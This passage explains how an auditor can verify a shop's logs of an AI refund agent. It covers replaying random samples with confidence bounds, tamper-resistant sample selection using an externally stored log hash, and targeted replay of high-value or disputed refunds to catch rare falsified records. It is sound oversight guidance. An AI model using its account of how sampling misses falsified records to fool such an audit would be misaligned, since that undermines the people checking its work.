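An auditor can check whether the shop's records are sound by replaying a random sample of them. If 300 randomly chosen runs all match on replay, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the mismatch rate in the whole archive is below about 1 percent. With one mismatch among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent.

This result concerns the records, not the quality of the decisions. To estimate the failure rate as well, the auditor should have someone independently judge the sampled decisions against the shop's rules. This review would also show how many wrong refunds in the sample the shop's own checks had missed.

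The auditor should expect an exact match only from playback. If rounding normally makes 4 percent of re-executions differ, 300 matches in a row would be almost impossible even with perfect records, so the auditor should compare mismatches in re-executed model calls with the measured baseline.

The auditor, not the shop, should choose the runs, and only after an outside witness has stored the log's latest hash. Otherwise, the shop could repair the selected records first. The auditor must also choose from a list that includes runs without logs. The auditor can do this by selecting refunds from the payment company's statement and then asking the shop for the matching records, although this leaves out tickets that the agent refused.

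Random samples often miss rare fraud. If someone has falsified 5 records out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 14 percent chance of including any of them. The auditor could therefore also replay every refund above a certain amount and every refund a customer has disputed, and report those results separately, because runs chosen for their risk can't be used to estimate the rate of falsified records in the whole archive.
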